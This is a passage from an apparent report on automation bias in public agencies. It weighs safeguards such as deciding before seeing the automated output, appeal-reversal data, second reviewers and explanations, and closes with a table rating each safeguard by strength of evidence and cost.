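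Alternatively, officials could record their own answer before seeing the output, then give a final answer. Suppose that in 500 files, officials change 40 wrong answers to right ones and 12 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the output. The agency gains 28 correct decisions, and the 12 files show where its staff wrongly deferred to the output. But having to answer first may make people more careful, so these officials could make fewer such mistakes than colleagues who see the output from the start.

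Reversals on appeal are the most readily available evidence because agencies already have them, but they are also the easiest to misread. For example, an agency might send 1,000 demands, of which 100 are wrong. If ten of the wrongly accused people appeal and five win, the agency could report that appeals overturned 0.5% of its demands, while a critic could say that half of all appeals succeeded. Neither figure measures the actual error rate, which is 10%.

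A claimant may also win because she produces a payslip that the official could not have obtained, and such a win is not evidence of whether the official deferred to the automated output. Reversals are more useful if someone records the reason for each one. After five successful appeals over the same employer's wage records, for example, the agency should search for everyone else who worked there.

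None of the experiments in this section tested a safeguard on benefit officials or detectives. The ratings in the table reflect that gap.

| Safeguard | Error it targets | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training about automation bias | Commission | Moderate for students; no effect found on omissions | Staff time, and possibly more rejections of sound outputs |
| Written reasons | Commission | Weak; justifying a judgment did not improve accuracy | Minutes on every file |
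| Accountability for results | Commission and omission | Mixed; it helped students but not pilots | Finding out who was right |
| Second reviewer | Commission and omission | Weak; no effect found when both people saw the output | Up to twice the staff time |
| Explanations | Commission | Mixed; they help when easy to check and can otherwise increase deference | Design work and false reassurance |
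| Confidence figures | Commission | Weak; better-placed trust did not make decisions more accurate | Testing the figures, and less attention to "certain" outputs |
| Deciding before seeing the output | Commission | Moderate for online volunteers | Slower work that users dislike |
| Blind or sequential examination | Commission | Good evidence of the problem among fingerprint examiners, less for the remedy | Someone to control the information |
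| Smaller caseloads | Commission and omission | Mixed findings on time pressure | More staff |
| Easier corrections | Commission | Moderate, from one large experiment | New software, and possibly careless rejections |
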